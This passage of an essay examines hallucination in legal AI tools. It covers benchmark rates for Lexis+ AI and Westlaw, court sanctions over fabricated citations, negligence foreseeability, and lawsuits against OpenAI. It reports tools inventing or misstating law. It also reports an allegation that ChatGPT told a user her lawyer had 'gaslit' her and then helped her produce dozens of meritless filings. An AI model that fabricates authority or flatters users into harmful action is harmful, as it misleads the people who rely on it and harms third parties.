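The percentages are only illustrative, but they show why the two failures need separate treatment. Invented cases are embarrassing but easy to find, whereas unsupported claims are harder to catch, particularly on an unsettled point. A lawyer who knows the area may notice a wrong statement of settled law, but has less to check an answer against when the courts haven't decided the question.

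Engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it, and guarding against it to warning about it. A designer could remove most invented cases by letting the tool cite only decisions in a database. An automatic lookup of the cited cases before the user sees the draft would be a guard. A notice that the tool makes mistakes is a warning. A ban on legal use in the terms of service is in effect a warning too, and Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* dismisses it as a disclaimer that shifts blame.

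### Retrieval in commercial legal tools

Legal publishers have relied mainly on retrieval, in which the tool searches a database and gives the model the documents it finds. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations on this basis. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, along with GPT-4 without retrieval.

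The researchers put together 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who worked only from the written instructions, agreed with 85.4% of their labels on a sample of 48.

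An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the question or gave no source. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
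| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 | about half |

Lexis+ AI and the two Thomson Reuters tools all hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But when the Thomson Reuters tools gave a direct answer, it wasn't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's tool, one of the two, also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to include something false.

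Many of the errors involved real documents. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. It also attributed one party's position to a court, and stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, something no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law while citing the decision that struck it down. Retrieval didn't eliminate fabrication, and Westlaw's tool also described a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

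Magesh and colleagues ran these tests between March and May 2024, so the rates don't describe the products on sale in 2026. The pattern has lasted, though: when Fan and colleagues gave newer general models web search, most of the bad references disappeared, but many real ones still didn't support the claims they were cited for.

The study only weakly supports the idea that unsettled questions are especially dangerous for such tools. Hallucinations were slightly more common on the questions about place and date, which included points on which courts disagree, but they were also common on general research questions. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions. However, one of those asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels, which is easier to doubt than a plausible argument about bankruptcy.

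Retrieval will probably still help less on an unsettled legal question. A single retrieved document can supply a fact that is rare in the training data, but no document contains the answer to a question that no court has decided. Many search systems rank documents by how similar their text is to the query, so they can return documents even when none are relevant.

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge. A similar search on an untested legal argument could return cases from the wrong state, or from before a change in the law. The general rule may also appear so often in the training data that the model follows it even when the retrieved document contains an exception.

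Designers can reduce this risk by having the tool name a case only when its confidence is high, and otherwise report "no authority found" as an ordinary result. They can also test the tool on plausible questions that have no answer. An empty reply would not always be the most useful one, because lawyers often argue unsettled points by analogy. A better design would list cases that decide the point separately from cases that are only analogous, and would leave the first list blank if no case decides the point.

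### What a citation check can establish

A program can confirm that a case exists by looking up its name and number, but someone still has to read the decision to see whether it supports the claim, and check whether later courts have overruled it. Even these checks can miss an error. In a trial run before the main study, Lexis+ AI linked to a real abortion decision that was still in force, but relied on that decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overruled.

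Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) that courts now often see false quotations and statements of law attributed to real cases. The court found 16 fabricated quotations in one reply brief. Fifteen were attributed to nine real decisions and one to the opposing side's brief, so checking that the cases existed wouldn't have exposed any of them. Searching each source for the quoted words should have exposed all 16, and software can do that.

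The brief contained five other serious misrepresentations of law or fact. In one, the lawyer claimed that an earlier court had reversed a sanction it had actually upheld, an error someone can catch only by reading the decision.

Checking only the beginning of a document saves time but gives weak evidence about the rest. If two of 20 citations are bad and could be anywhere, a lawyer who checks five will miss both 55% of the time. The lawyer is more likely to miss both if the five come from the opening and errors become more common later, as Chakrabarti found in long factual answers. Assuming a steady rise, about 13% of the claims in the first quarter of an answer from one of his models would be unsupported, compared with about 22% in the rest.

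Checking five citations chosen at random would at least give a fair estimate of the error rate. That may help a law firm decide whether to buy a tool, but it isn't enough to approve a court filing, where one invented case can lead to a sanction.

### Foreseeability in law

In negligence law, foreseeability concerns what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have anticipated. A shopkeeper who leaves a floor wet can be liable without being able to predict which customer will slip, or when. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case from 1963, Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole, and the explosion badly burned a boy. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

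The American judge Learned Hand expressed a related idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Courts seldom calculate these quantities, but the reasoning is close to the engineer's. In the example of the brief, looking up 20 cases might take an hour, and it cuts the chance of filing an invented one from 33% to under 1%. A lawyer can see that this is worth doing without knowing which citation is false or where in the draft it will appear.

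### Lawyers' duties and *Fletcher*

Restrepo and colleagues apply their account of fabrication to the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct. The duty of competence requires lawyers to keep up with the risks of relevant technology, including chatbots' tendency to make things up. Diligence, they argue, requires lawyers to independently verify every citation, quotation and holding in an AI draft, because a fabrication can follow a long correct passage. Supervising lawyers are also responsible for how their staff use the tools. In one Massachusetts case, a senior lawyer tried to blame interns for fictitious citations.

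The duty of candor differs because it prohibits *knowingly* making a false statement to a court. Restrepo and colleagues therefore treat the first unnoticed fabrication as a failure of competence or diligence, which becomes a failure of candor if the lawyer keeps relying on the material after learning, or having strong reason to suspect, that it is false. They read *Mata* this way because the sanctions there depended on what the lawyers did after the court questioned the cited cases.

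In *Fletcher*, the lawyer was also dishonest, but about how the errors had arisen. She had filed the brief in an appeal against an earlier sanctions order. When the court asked about the errors, she first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. When asked directly, she admitted using it, but said she had done so only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court didn't believe her and concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief. It fined her $2,500, and Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

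Restrepo and colleagues think their theory undermines the excuse that a lawyer couldn't have imagined such a failure. The Fifth Circuit rejected ignorance as an excuse without using the theory. Elrod pointed to years of news stories, professional courses, articles and warnings from judges, and to 239 cases in Charlotin's database of AI hallucinations involving American lawyers. She also cited OpenAI's explanation of why language models hallucinate. This is evidence that lawyers should expect fabrications in general, which is enough to require them to check.

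The court had earlier considered a rule requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It decided existing rules were sufficient. The federal court for northern Texas, however, requires lawyers to disclose AI use on the first page of a brief. Disclosure may lead a judge or opponent to look more closely at the brief, but it doesn't verify the contents.

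A fabricated citation doesn't automatically lead to punishment. Restrepo and colleagues note that the court in *United States v. Cohen* declined to impose sanctions because nobody had established bad faith. A client who sues for malpractice must also show that the lawyer's failure caused a loss, such as the dismissal of a claim.

### Claims against developers

It is much less clear when a developer is liable. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer is suing over the help ChatGPT gave Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), the insurer alleges that she gave the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. It agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to produce more than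 60 filings over two lawsuits.

Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. It is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law, RTÉ reports in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on 9 October 2026.

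The licensing claim may depend on Nippon Life's choice of statute. Illinois has barred corporations from providing legal services since 1917, but Nippon Life relied on an older law originally written for unlicensed individuals.

For the other claims, the dispute is partly about whether foreseeability is enough. *Designed to Cross* argues that these claims require only that OpenAI's system "foreseeably produced meritless filings" that harmed someone else, and a National Law Review article takes the same view of the abuse-of-process claim. OpenAI maintains that aiding an abuse of process and interfering with a contract require knowledge and intent, and that ChatGPT can't have either. If the court agrees that the claims require knowledge and intent, showing that the company knew chatbots sometimes encourage bad lawsuits won't be enough.

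Nippon Life has tried to fill this gap by alleging in its complaint that ChatGPT "was aware of the settlement agreement", as quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. It has since focused more on OpenAI itself, arguing that the company showed intent in how it trained the model and knew about the conversations because it monitored chats. These are allegations, and a court would have to decide whether training a model to be helpful can amount to an intention to break one particular contract.

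Fabrication plays a small part in the case. Kalish mentions one invented citation among the filings, and Nippon Life objects mostly to the volume of litigation and its lack of merit. A win for the insurer would therefore not establish that developers must pay for hallucinations.

Some lawsuits over medical advice are closer to that question because they concern harm to people who relied on an answer. *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* (Law360) reports that a Florida pastor claims inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy claim the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive.

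Whether product-liability law applies at all is also in dispute. In lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). On the other side, Restrepo and colleagues cite *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court let product-liability and negligence claims about an algorithm's design past a motion to dismiss. That ruling did not decide the merits of the claims, which concerned a different kind of system.

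### When behaviour is hard to predict

Foreseeability is hard to apply to unpredictable systems because it depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Nobody could have foreseen a particular invented case in a particular brief, but if the harm is described as "a false statement", practically every factual error is foreseeable, and developers could end up liable for whatever their models get wrong. Courts also face this choice with ordinary products such as ladders, but those can fail in far fewer ways than a chatbot, which can write almost anything.

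The problem is greatest with behaviour that nobody has seen, because a developer can hardly guard against a failure it has no reason to expect. It can also arise when the harm depends on what a user does next. OpenAI argues in one of the Florida cases that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

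This objection is much weaker for fabricated citations. They have appeared in many court cases, they take a familiar form, and OpenAI has published research on their causes. Designers can also foresee that litigants without lawyers will use the tools. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of these litigants' filings. Someone who has never used a legal database is less likely than a lawyer to check a citation, and designers can take that into account.

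A developer isn't liable for a harm just because it was foreseeable. The law must also recognise a duty to the person harmed, and the developer may be able to show that it took reasonable precautions. A lawyer who ignored a clear warning and skipped an easy check would probably bear much of the blame.

### Conclusions that don't need the tipping-point theory

Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge that courts don't need their theory to sanction lawyers for unverified fabrications, and that their strongest legal conclusion rests on existing professional rules. The duties to check every citation and supervise staff don't depend on the theory, and neither does the warning against trusting a whole document because its opening is accurate. Even if errors were scattered at random, a partial check would often miss them.

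Their more specific claims do depend on the theory. Without it, no one has a basis for telling a court that an unsettled question triggers fabrication through a known mechanism, or that a developer could have calculated the step at which the output would turn false.

That calculation would matter in some lawsuits if it worked. In many American states, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design is defective must show that a safer design was feasible, and a reliable advance warning could be part of that safer design. For now, the plaintiff would have a stronger argument by pointing to automatic citation lookup, which needs no new science, or to the probes that flag doubtful names as a model writes, which researchers have at least tested on real answers.
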